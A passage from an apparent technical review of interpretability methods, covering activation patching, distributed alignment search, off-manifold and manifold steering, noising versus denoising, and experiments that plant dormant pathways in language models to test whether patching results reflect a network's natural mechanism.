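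The score is the sum of the three units. The answer is class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two visited states, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class B state to turn it into class A.

| State | h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
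| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, so both succeed by the usual measure. For B₁, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. An experimenter who saw only the answers would think this patch had engaged the network's normal way of recognising class A.

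Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating the hidden unit. This is true of B₁ but not of B₂, where unit 3 stays at zero and unit 1 changes the decision. The hidden layer's activations are then (0.25, 0, 0), the same as for A₁. So activations that no input produces in one layer can lead to activations in the next layer that some input does produce.

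Even the patch to B₂ isn't entirely natural, because unit 1 is active only because h₄ contributes 0.25 to it, and h₄ is zero in both class A states. The network reaches a normal hidden state from an abnormal combination of inputs.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project each patched state onto the convex hull of the class A states, here the line between A₁ and A₂. Both patched states land on the average of A₁ and A₂, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where every unit outputs zero and the answer goes back to B. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the visited states. But the network doesn't classify the average of the two class A states as A either, so the check rejects both patches, although only the patch to B₁ used the hidden unit.

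Hidden pathways of this sort involve a unit that normally does nothing, but a patch can also mislead when all the coordinates are active and two of them normally cancel. In another example from the paper, the output is y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ equals h₂ on every real input, so the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching h₂ alone from the second state into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives y = −1. The decision flips, which wrongly suggests that it depends on h₂. Patching h₁ and h₂ together would leave y at 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

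### Effects that appear only in another context

Sometimes an intervention has no visible side effect in the contexts a researcher tests, but changes the behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, to the ReLU network, along with a context value v₄ that raises the score for C. The three classes now score as follows:

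- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + v₄ − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. After the patch to B₁, unit 3 is at 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v₄ − 0.5. If v₄ is below 0.75, the answer is A and the patch appears to work. Above 0.75, the answer becomes C. Without the patch, none of the four natural states gives C unless v₄ exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tests only values of v₄ below 0.75 will miss the problem.

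Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context. They recommend that researchers report any departure outside the null-space and repeat their interventions in varied contexts. For the second, they propose projecting the patched state onto a flat approximation of the nearest natural states, adding the part the projection leaves out to a range of other natural states, and checking whether the output changes. This procedure can still miss a dormant change if the test set lacks the relevant context.

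### Why harm depends on the claim

In a talk about the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim that researchers have found *a* pathway that does X from the claim that they have found *the* pathway that does X. The patch to B₁ supports the first claim by showing that unit 3 can produce the answer A, which would be useful to someone who only wanted to control the network. It doesn't support the second, because the network never uses unit 3 on natural class A inputs.

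No list of harmless departures can be complete, because whether a departure is harmful depends on how strong and detailed the claim is. For example, the patch to B₂ is good evidence that unit 1 can signal class A, but bad evidence about which inputs normally activate unit 1.

Researchers also have good reasons to leave the visited states on purpose. To test whether a direction lies in the behavioural null-space, they have to move activations along it and check whether the network's behaviour changes. When two variables always change together in the data, researchers can tell which one the network uses only by combining values that never occur together there. Medical trials assign treatments at random for a similar reason, to break a correlation that exists outside the trial.

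An unnatural result can be the most informative one. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes sentences such as "The maximum of 3 and 10 is". When activations from a run with 60 and 10 were successfully patched in, the model answered 3. No sensible unpatched run would give the smaller number, but the mistake shows that the patched activations encode the position of the larger number ("the first one"), which the model then uses to look up the number at that position. If the activations had encoded the value, the answer would have been 60.

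### Training DAS to stay near natural activations

When the claim does concern the natural mechanism, one remedy is to penalise interventions for moving activations outside the states the network visits. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, introduced in Grant (2025), *Model Alignment Search*, to compare artificial networks with brains, for which researchers have recordings of neural activity but often can't intervene.

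Suppose that a DAS swap should give a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The experimenter collects natural activations from inputs that really have these values and averages them to get a target, h_CL. The loss is then

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where ĥ is the activation after the swap and cos is the cosine similarity. DAS minimises its usual loss plus ε·L_CL, and the weight ε determines how strongly the training favours natural-looking states.

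On the price-tagging task, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. The dataset contained few inputs with the right combination of values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable input for each swap.

They tested a modified version on simulated activations. This version applies the loss only to the directions DAS has assigned to a variable. The data had ten classes in a grid of two values by five, with added noise and 16 irrelevant dimensions, and a small network learned to identify the class. The figures below are for swaps on classes held out from training.

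| Training of the alignment | Earth mover's distance along the two features | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified counterfactual latent loss alone | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The distance fell by more than three quarters, but accuracy had almost no room to improve. The counterfactual latent loss did better in a harder test, where the alignment was trained on one group of classes and applied to another group with different spacing. Across 30 trained alignments, each 0.01 increase in distance was associated with about 0.34 percentage points lower accuracy on the unfamiliar group, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that distance caused the errors, because the alignments came from three combinations of losses that may differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

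The method assumes that inputs with the required combination of values exist, that the researcher's hypothesis labels them correctly, and that their average is a reasonable target. The ReLU network violates the last assumption. The average of its two class A states scores zero, so a loss that pulled patched activations towards this average would pull them towards a state the network assigns to class B. Averaging can cause the same problem when the visited states form a curve, as it did in mean ablation of the outputs on a circle.

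### Steering along a curve

Steering changes a network's activations in order to change its behaviour, usually by moving them along a straight line from one concept towards another. If the visited states curve, the straight line leaves them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried following the curve instead. (A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.)

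They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 dimensions, averaged them for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. For weekdays the curve forms a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Manifold steering moves the activation along this curve from, say, Tuesday to Friday. Straight-line steering starts and ends at the same two points, so the methods differ only in the path between them.

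Moving along the curve shifted the model's probabilities smoothly through the days in order. Moving along the straight line made probability jump between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more probable than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's natural output probabilities and measured the steered outputs' average distance from it along the path.

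They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a natural sequence of outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked how closely these followed the curve through the activations. The table reports this fit as R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Task | Distance from natural outputs: curve | Distance from natural outputs: straight line | R² of activations found by search | R² of straight line |
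|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to natural ones. The reverse experiment is somewhat weaker evidence, because the search covered only the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most. It could not have found a route through the thousands of others, where a hidden pathway might lie.

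Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the car's position along the activation curve produced a smooth drive up the hill, while steering along the straight line produced blurred frames and then a sudden jump. They calculated the network's "output" for the car's position from the distances between activations, so it was bound to agree with the curve to some extent. The blurred frames are better evidence because they come from the network's decoder.

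Other experiments support the role of curvature. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's activations encoded a bell-shaped distribution of numbers, and researchers tried to move its mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activations in a straight line made the distribution too wide, while moving them along the manifold preserved its width. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial manifolds and found that straight-line steering failed once the curvature passed a threshold. The two paths almost coincide where the manifold is nearly flat, as *PersonaManifold* (2026) found for some pairs of personas, so computing the curved path gains little there.

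Manifold steering assumes that the researcher knows the right answer for each input, the order of the concepts, and whether they form a loop or an open line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, point out how heavily the method depends on these assumptions. They also decline to claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since each task supplies only a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each. The points on the curve between Tuesday and Wednesday may not be activations that any input produces. They are guesses about where such an activation would be, and the only evidence for them is that the outputs are natural.

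Oozeer and colleagues replace the labels and the order with a learned measure of distance, under which two activations are close if they lead to similar outputs. Their paths ended with 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability on the target as the better of the two older methods. Outputs along the paths were more natural for weekdays and months but less so for letters and ages. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) assumes even less about the shape. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on a large sample of activations and uses it to keep steered activations realistic. This method still depends on a representative sample, and an activation can be realistic in general but wrong for the particular sentence.

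### Why a nearby state can still mislead

Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. In their ReLU network, the patched versions of B₁ and B₂ are both exactly 0.5 from the class A average, yet only one uses the hidden unit. The state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.01) is only 0.01 from that average, but its entire score comes from the hidden unit. Whether a patch activates the unit depends on where the unit's threshold lies, and a threshold can run along the edge of the visited states. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran tests with deliberately planted pathways and found that patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than other successful patches.

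Natural outputs don't prove that the mechanism is natural either. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the concept the model was about to output, at layer 28 of 32, and they list steering intermediate variables as future work. That late in the network, an activation that closely resembles the one for "Wednesday" will produce "Wednesday" almost regardless of how the model would normally reach that answer, but most claims about mechanisms concern the earlier steps.

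Moving along the manifold can also hide which part of an activation the network uses. In the number-comparison task, Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen's activations for numbers lie on a curve, but patching along a single straight direction in layer 13 was enough to change which number the model chose. An attention head copies the first number's value along this direction to the position of the second number, where the model adds the two and MLP neurons compare them. A patch along the straight direction can leave the curve, but it isolates the quantity that the comparison depends on. Steering along the curve would change that quantity and everything else that varies between numbers, so the experimenter couldn't tell which change mattered. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparison, since tasks such as adding days of the week may well use the curve.

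In the extreme case, a researcher could replace a layer's entire activation, at every token position, with the activation from another input. The result is always a visited state, so no hidden pathway can interfere, and the network gives the other input's answer. But the researcher learns nothing about where in the layer that answer was encoded. Finding that out requires changing some coordinates and leaving others alone, which, by the theorem on boxes, usually risks creating a state that no input produces.

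## Proofs and tests of what single-component interventions miss

Most ablation studies change one component at a time. Even with a harmless replacement value, this can miss components that the network relies on. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. Because the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw or without Billy's, removing one throw at a time suggests that neither rock mattered.

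The causes can also be graded. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the input of a unit that applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The unit outputs 0.998 with both neurons active, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. The effects of removing each neuron alone add up to 0.09, less than a fifth of the effect of removing both, so a study that keeps only components with large effects could discard both neurons. In a related case, preemption, the second cause acts only when the first is absent, as Backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

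Mueller's other problem is that an outcome can depend on one event, and that event on an earlier one, without the outcome depending on the earlier event. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose head A outputs 1, a later head B copies A's output, and the logit difference is 4 − A + B. Zeroing B lowers the logit difference from 4 to 3, and zeroing A changes B from 1 to 0. But zeroing A leaves the logit difference at 4, because it removes both A's contribution of −1 and B's contribution of +1.

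If B depends on A and the output depends on B, then the output also depends on A, provided that A can give B every value B can take and that every path from A to the output runs through B. Mueller expects the second condition to fail for most neurons and heads, because a signal can also pass through the many other units in B's layer, and the number of paths grows rapidly with the distance between layers.

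As a result, searching only for effects on the output can leave gaps in a circuit. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model, contained a layer 3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that produced it. Mueller searched for whatever changed the feature itself, and found a chain of earlier features that runs from particular numbers to lists of numbers to increasing lists. The search also found a feature for numbers in citations, which probably reflects the sample of text more than the mechanism.

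Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually add their effects, which leaves each one detectable. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that favour what a vision-language model already knows over what an image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together flipped many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any one head alone did not flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. But ablating heads one at a time still reduced the answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so an experimenter would miss these heads only by counting flipped answers instead of measuring the margin.

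### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising inserts a component's output from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, to test whether the component is necessary to maintain a behaviour. Denoising inserts the component's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

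Suppose two parallel components, A and B, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how far each experiment moves the logit difference, which is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Logit difference | Noising A alone | Noising both | Denoising A alone | Denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: 4 if A or B is 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND: 4 if A and B are both 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
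| Sum: 2A + 2B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

B gives the same results as A. So noising one component at a time finds both parts of the AND gate and neither part of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse.

Denoising can also miss a component that matters when components form a chain. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already reflects everything before it, but denoising the head alone doesn't, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted.

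*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an automatic circuit search can miss half of an OR gate and still return a circuit that performs the task. A search that noises connections one after another will drop the first half it tests, since removing it changes nothing, and keep the second, which has then become essential. If it tests them in the opposite order, it keeps the other half.

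To address this, they search in both directions and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The small effect of removing one OR connection is weak evidence for the label, because noising had already failed to find those connections. Better evidence is that the OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as redundancy would predict. However, the proportions of the three types depended on the search algorithm, so the study can't establish how common OR gates are.

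### The interaction between a component and the rest of the network

Noising and denoising differ by an exact amount. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is the clean run's output, minus the outputs of the noised and denoised runs, plus the corrupted run's output. In the table above, this gives 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 for the OR gate, 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 for the AND gate and 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the sum.

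The size of the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and how sharply the later layers curve. If the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant), the interaction is zero. Similar prompts also keep it small. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, noising and denoising gave similar rankings of the heads when the corrupted prompt swapped the names (a rank correlation of 0.919), but much less similar rankings when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names (0.509).

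The disagreement affects some of the best-known heads. With unrelated names, denoising Name Mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head, while noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Denoising the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads had almost no effect, although all of them ranked among the top 26 heads under noising.

Measuring every head separately doesn't predict the effect of noising several together either. Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The effect of the heads outside the circuit depended on whether the circuit was intact. When it was, noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit was also noised, they pushed the output toward the wrong name, so noising them raised the logit difference by about 1.08.

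This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in networks compiled with Tracr. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks, so a method that recovers circuits perfectly in compiled networks may still fail in trained ones.

A network with 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads, too many to test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets the ideal that every subset containing the important components should reproduce the network's output, but it tests only random subsets and ones that an adversary chooses.

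### Two lines in a plane

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask more generally which hypotheses a set of patching experiments could ever tell apart. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, they answer this by looking at the states the experiments produce, before anyone measures an effect.

Suppose component A feeds a later component B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. B normally computes b = 2a, and on the clean prompt a = 1 and b = 2. Patching A makes B recompute, so the state moves along the line b = 2a. Patching B leaves A at its clean value, so the state moves along the line a = 1. Single patches can produce only states on these two lines, whatever values the experimenter tries.

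Now take two hypotheses about the logit difference y:

y₁ = a + b

y₂ = a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

| Intervention | a | b | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Patch A and hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The extra term in y₂ is zero on both lines, so single patches can't detect it. But it matters to anyone who reuses a measured effect. When A is clean, raising b from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the logit difference under either hypothesis. When a is 3, the same change adds 3 under y₁ but 9 under y₂.

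Among cubic polynomials in a and b, a 3-dimensional space is undetectable in this way. A cubic has 10 coefficients, one for each of 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along a line, it becomes a cubic in one variable, which 4 numbers determine. Two lines give 8 numbers, but the lines cross at the clean state, where the two cubics must agree, which leaves 7. The remaining 3 dimensions are spanned by g = (a − 1)(b − 2a), ag and bg.

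With k components and affine connections, single patches produce k lines through the clean state. Each line supplies 3 numbers besides the value at the clean state, which all the lines share. Single patches therefore fix 1 + 3k dimensions of the space of cubics in k variables, which has C(3 + k, k) dimensions. For five components, that is 16 of 56, which leaves 40 (71.4%) undetectable, compared with 30% for two components. These percentages are shares of the hypotheses under consideration and don't measure how likely a real network is to contain a hidden term.

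Other kinds of connection leave less room. A hidden polynomial has to be zero along the whole path that B follows when A changes, which is harder if the path is complicated. Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, gives in the simplest case a path of the form

b = β + ωa/√(κa² + ε)

where the Greek letters are constants. Squaring to remove the root gives (b − β)²(κa² + ε) − ω²a² = 0, a polynomial of degree 4. Multiplying by the factor for the other line, a − a₀ (where a₀ is A's clean value), gives degree 5, so no term of degree 4 or less can hide. If the connection is a softmax or a sigmoid gate, its path satisfies no polynomial equation at all, and no polynomial term can hide, whatever its degree.

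These proofs assume one number per component and a continuous range of patches. In trained networks the states scatter around the line, so Kadu and colleagues also examined 185 recorded runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches could in principle distinguish all cubic hypotheses in every run, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the mean square of the predicted hidden term was more than ten times larger when both layers were patched than when only one was. This reanalysis of data they had already inspected shows how visible such a term would be, but does not establish whether the networks contain one.

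Kadu and colleagues call the states that a set of interventions can produce its "reachable set". Patching both components reaches (3, 5) in this sense, whether or not any real input produces that state, and regardless of which weights training could reach.

### Letting B recompute or holding it fixed

Patching A and letting B recompute measures A's total effect, including its effect through B. Patching A while holding B at a chosen value measures a controlled direct effect. In the earlier example, where B cancels A and the logit difference is 4 − A + B, zeroing A has a total effect of 0. With B held at its clean value of 1, zeroing A raises the logit difference from 4 to 5, a direct effect of 1.

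The direct effect can depend on the value at which B is held. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that works only alongside aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The total effect of treatment is recovery. The drug's direct effect is also recovery if aspirin is held at a normal dose, but there is no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero.

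Holding B fixed still leaves a blind spot. It replaces the line b = 2a with b = 2 in the plane of a and b, so the undetectable term becomes (a − 1)(b − 2). Each design can detect a term that the other misses.

### Testing whether a head's effect carries over

Kadu and colleagues propose measuring the interaction directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A's output set to u and B's set to v, and let a₀ and b₀ be the clean outputs. The transport contrast is

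T(u, v) = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀)] − [Y(a₀, v) − Y(a₀, b₀)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is its effect while A is clean. If T is zero, the two effects are the same, so B's effect measured with A clean still holds after A has changed. For u = 3 and v = 5, T is 0 under y₁ and 6 under y₂. Single patches give only the second bracket, so the test needs two more runs for each pair of values. Epidemiologists use the same difference of four outcomes to separate interaction from mediation, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*.

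Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, with four S-Inhibition heads as A and three Name Movers as B. Of 36 combinations of head pair and prompt, 31 passed their checks, and they tested 256 pairs of replacement outputs in each. In the median run, T had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. Individual states could deviate much more, and the largest contrast within a run was typically 17.4% of that effect.

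This answer could not have come from single patches. A cubic model fitted to the single-patch data predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

Kadu and colleagues then fixed their criteria in advance and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The typical contrast had to be below 0.10 logits, and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, in at least seven templates. It met both criteria in all eight. The first criterion was lenient, at more than ten times the original median. The second was stricter, but 1% of the full range is roughly 6.5% of the typical effect, because the range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment.

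Kadu and colleagues had also planned a comparison with four early heads that have no known role in the task. It failed their standard for precision, because only 111 of 268 control runs gave a contrast more than ten times the numerical noise. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, since the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. The plan required every criterion to pass, so they still class the overall result as exploratory.

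The test also bypasses the main way these heads are thought to work together. S-Inhibition heads change where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they write, but the experiment forces the Name Mover's output to a chosen value. The result shows only that the rest of the network combines the two forced outputs almost additively. Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10 of a network whose last layer is 11, which leaves little computation in which the outputs could interact.

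A head with a small contrast for one pair may still depend on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of −2.281 logits for Name Mover 9.9, hundreds of times the size of the typical contrast here. They compared the head's effect when the rest of the network was processing a clean or a corrupted prompt, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition head at a time. A Name Mover's measured effect may therefore stay nearly the same when one earlier head changes, yet poorly predict its effect when many components change together.

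## Experiments with planted mechanisms

When a patch makes a network give the expected answer, the answer may come from the mechanism the network normally uses or from a hidden pathway that only the patch activates. Nobody knows which in an ordinary trained network, so nobody can check a method meant to tell the two apart. Hand-built networks and networks compiled with Tracr have known mechanisms, but they lack much of what makes trained networks hard to study. Liu and Chen instead take a trained language model and add a pathway that none of their test prompts activates. They can then run each intervention with the pathway on and off to see whether the result depends on it.

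The work follows a dispute over whether patching a direction can create the mechanism that it appears to reveal.

### Combining two directions that do nothing alone

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) start with a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden activations, h = (x, 0, x), and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third activation passes x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is zero on every input, so they call it dormant.

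Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run on the input 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along a unit vector v adds (v·h_source − v·h_base)v to the activations. In the last row, the two projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The projections differ only because h₁ differs between the runs, but the patch puts half of that difference into h₂, where it affects the output. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that v carries the input. Checking whether any input produces the patched state wouldn't help here, because patching h₃ also gives a state that no input produces.

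In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP block in layer 8 on the indirect-object task. The block comes after the S-Inhibition heads and before the Name Movers, and earlier work had found no significant role for it. They used DAS to find one direction that seemed to encode the order of the two names, then patched it between sentences that differed only in that order.

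| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction can't affect the output by itself, but removing it eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream hardly depends on its disconnected part, where "disconnected" means only that the part doesn't affect the three Name Movers' queries. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the block has learned.

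They expect most MLP blocks between two communicating components to contain one. The residual stream carries the signal past the block, so the block's neurons vary with it even if the network doesn't use them. The block's output matrix can also write to any direction in the stream, including the one that later components read. In GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that changed which fact the model recalled, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. This may explain why editing the weights of one MLP layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

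### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the effect as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations and argue that the test for it can reject a genuine direction.

Their example is h₃ in the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with the second part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains. h₃ therefore looks illusory by this test, although it is the one direction that carries the signal.

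The result depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues define their patches with unit vectors. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the patch produces (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the whole effect returns. (A footnote in the reply incorrectly states that rescaling would make the loss larger.) However, the illusory direction v also passes the test after rescaling. The network has only one output, so once the disconnected part is removed, every direction that affects the output points the same way. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps only 20%, the reverse of what the test should show. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes to 768 dimensions.

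The two sides also disagree about what counts as a real part of a network. Wu and colleagues point out that the copying network's output can be rewritten as (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃, or x − x + x. On this reading, v carries a real copy of the input, which another copy normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that a rotation of the hidden layer would exchange the roles of v and h₃. They still think exact cancellation is an unlikely explanation in a language model, because it would have to occur in almost every MLP block between two communicating components. The experiment with random weights supports them, since training can't have put cancelling copies in random weights.

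Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also note that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean that a probability went from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible in principle, but on this task GPT-2 normally puts the odds on the right name at about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% in the logit difference would reduce them to about 6 to 1.

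Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so DAS could learn to return the second prompt's answer. The experiment on name order avoided this problem because it tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, they got almost the same results: 4% of answers changed as predicted in the MLP block and about 70% in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger, who led the original DAS paper and signed the reply, also co-authored the conference version of the disputed paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). There, he and his co-authors add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, and they recommend applying such methods to the residual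 stream. So both sides accept that a patch can work in this way, but they left open how often it happens in practice. Grant and colleagues later added that there was still no principled way to classify the harmful cases.

### Planting a pathway in a language model

Liu and Chen planted pathways in four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks in which the model chooses between two fixed answers, subject-verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet", followed by "are" or "is") and gender ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he" or "she"). An intervention changes the residual stream at one layer and token position, and succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the other prompt.

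The planted units are two or four layers later. Each one computes

a(x) = ReLU(u·x̃(x) − b), with b = max u·x̃ + δ

where x̃ is the input to that layer's MLP block at the last token and u is a chosen direction. The maximum covers all the benchmark prompts, and δ is a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. If u·x̃ never exceeds 4 on the prompts and δ is 0.2, for example, the unit stays at zero until an intervention pushes u·x̃ above 4.2. The model's behaviour on the prompts therefore doesn't change.

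Each configuration has 24 such units. Half respond to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so a patch can activate them by going too far in a normal direction. The other half respond to directions in which natural activations barely vary, much like the dormant directions in the earlier dispute. Liu and Chen compared four ways of connecting the units to the output:

- In the silent family, new units write directly to the residual stream.
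- In the hijack family, the units drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- In the distributed family, they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In the in-range family, they drive 128 neurons but keep each within the range it has on natural prompts, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

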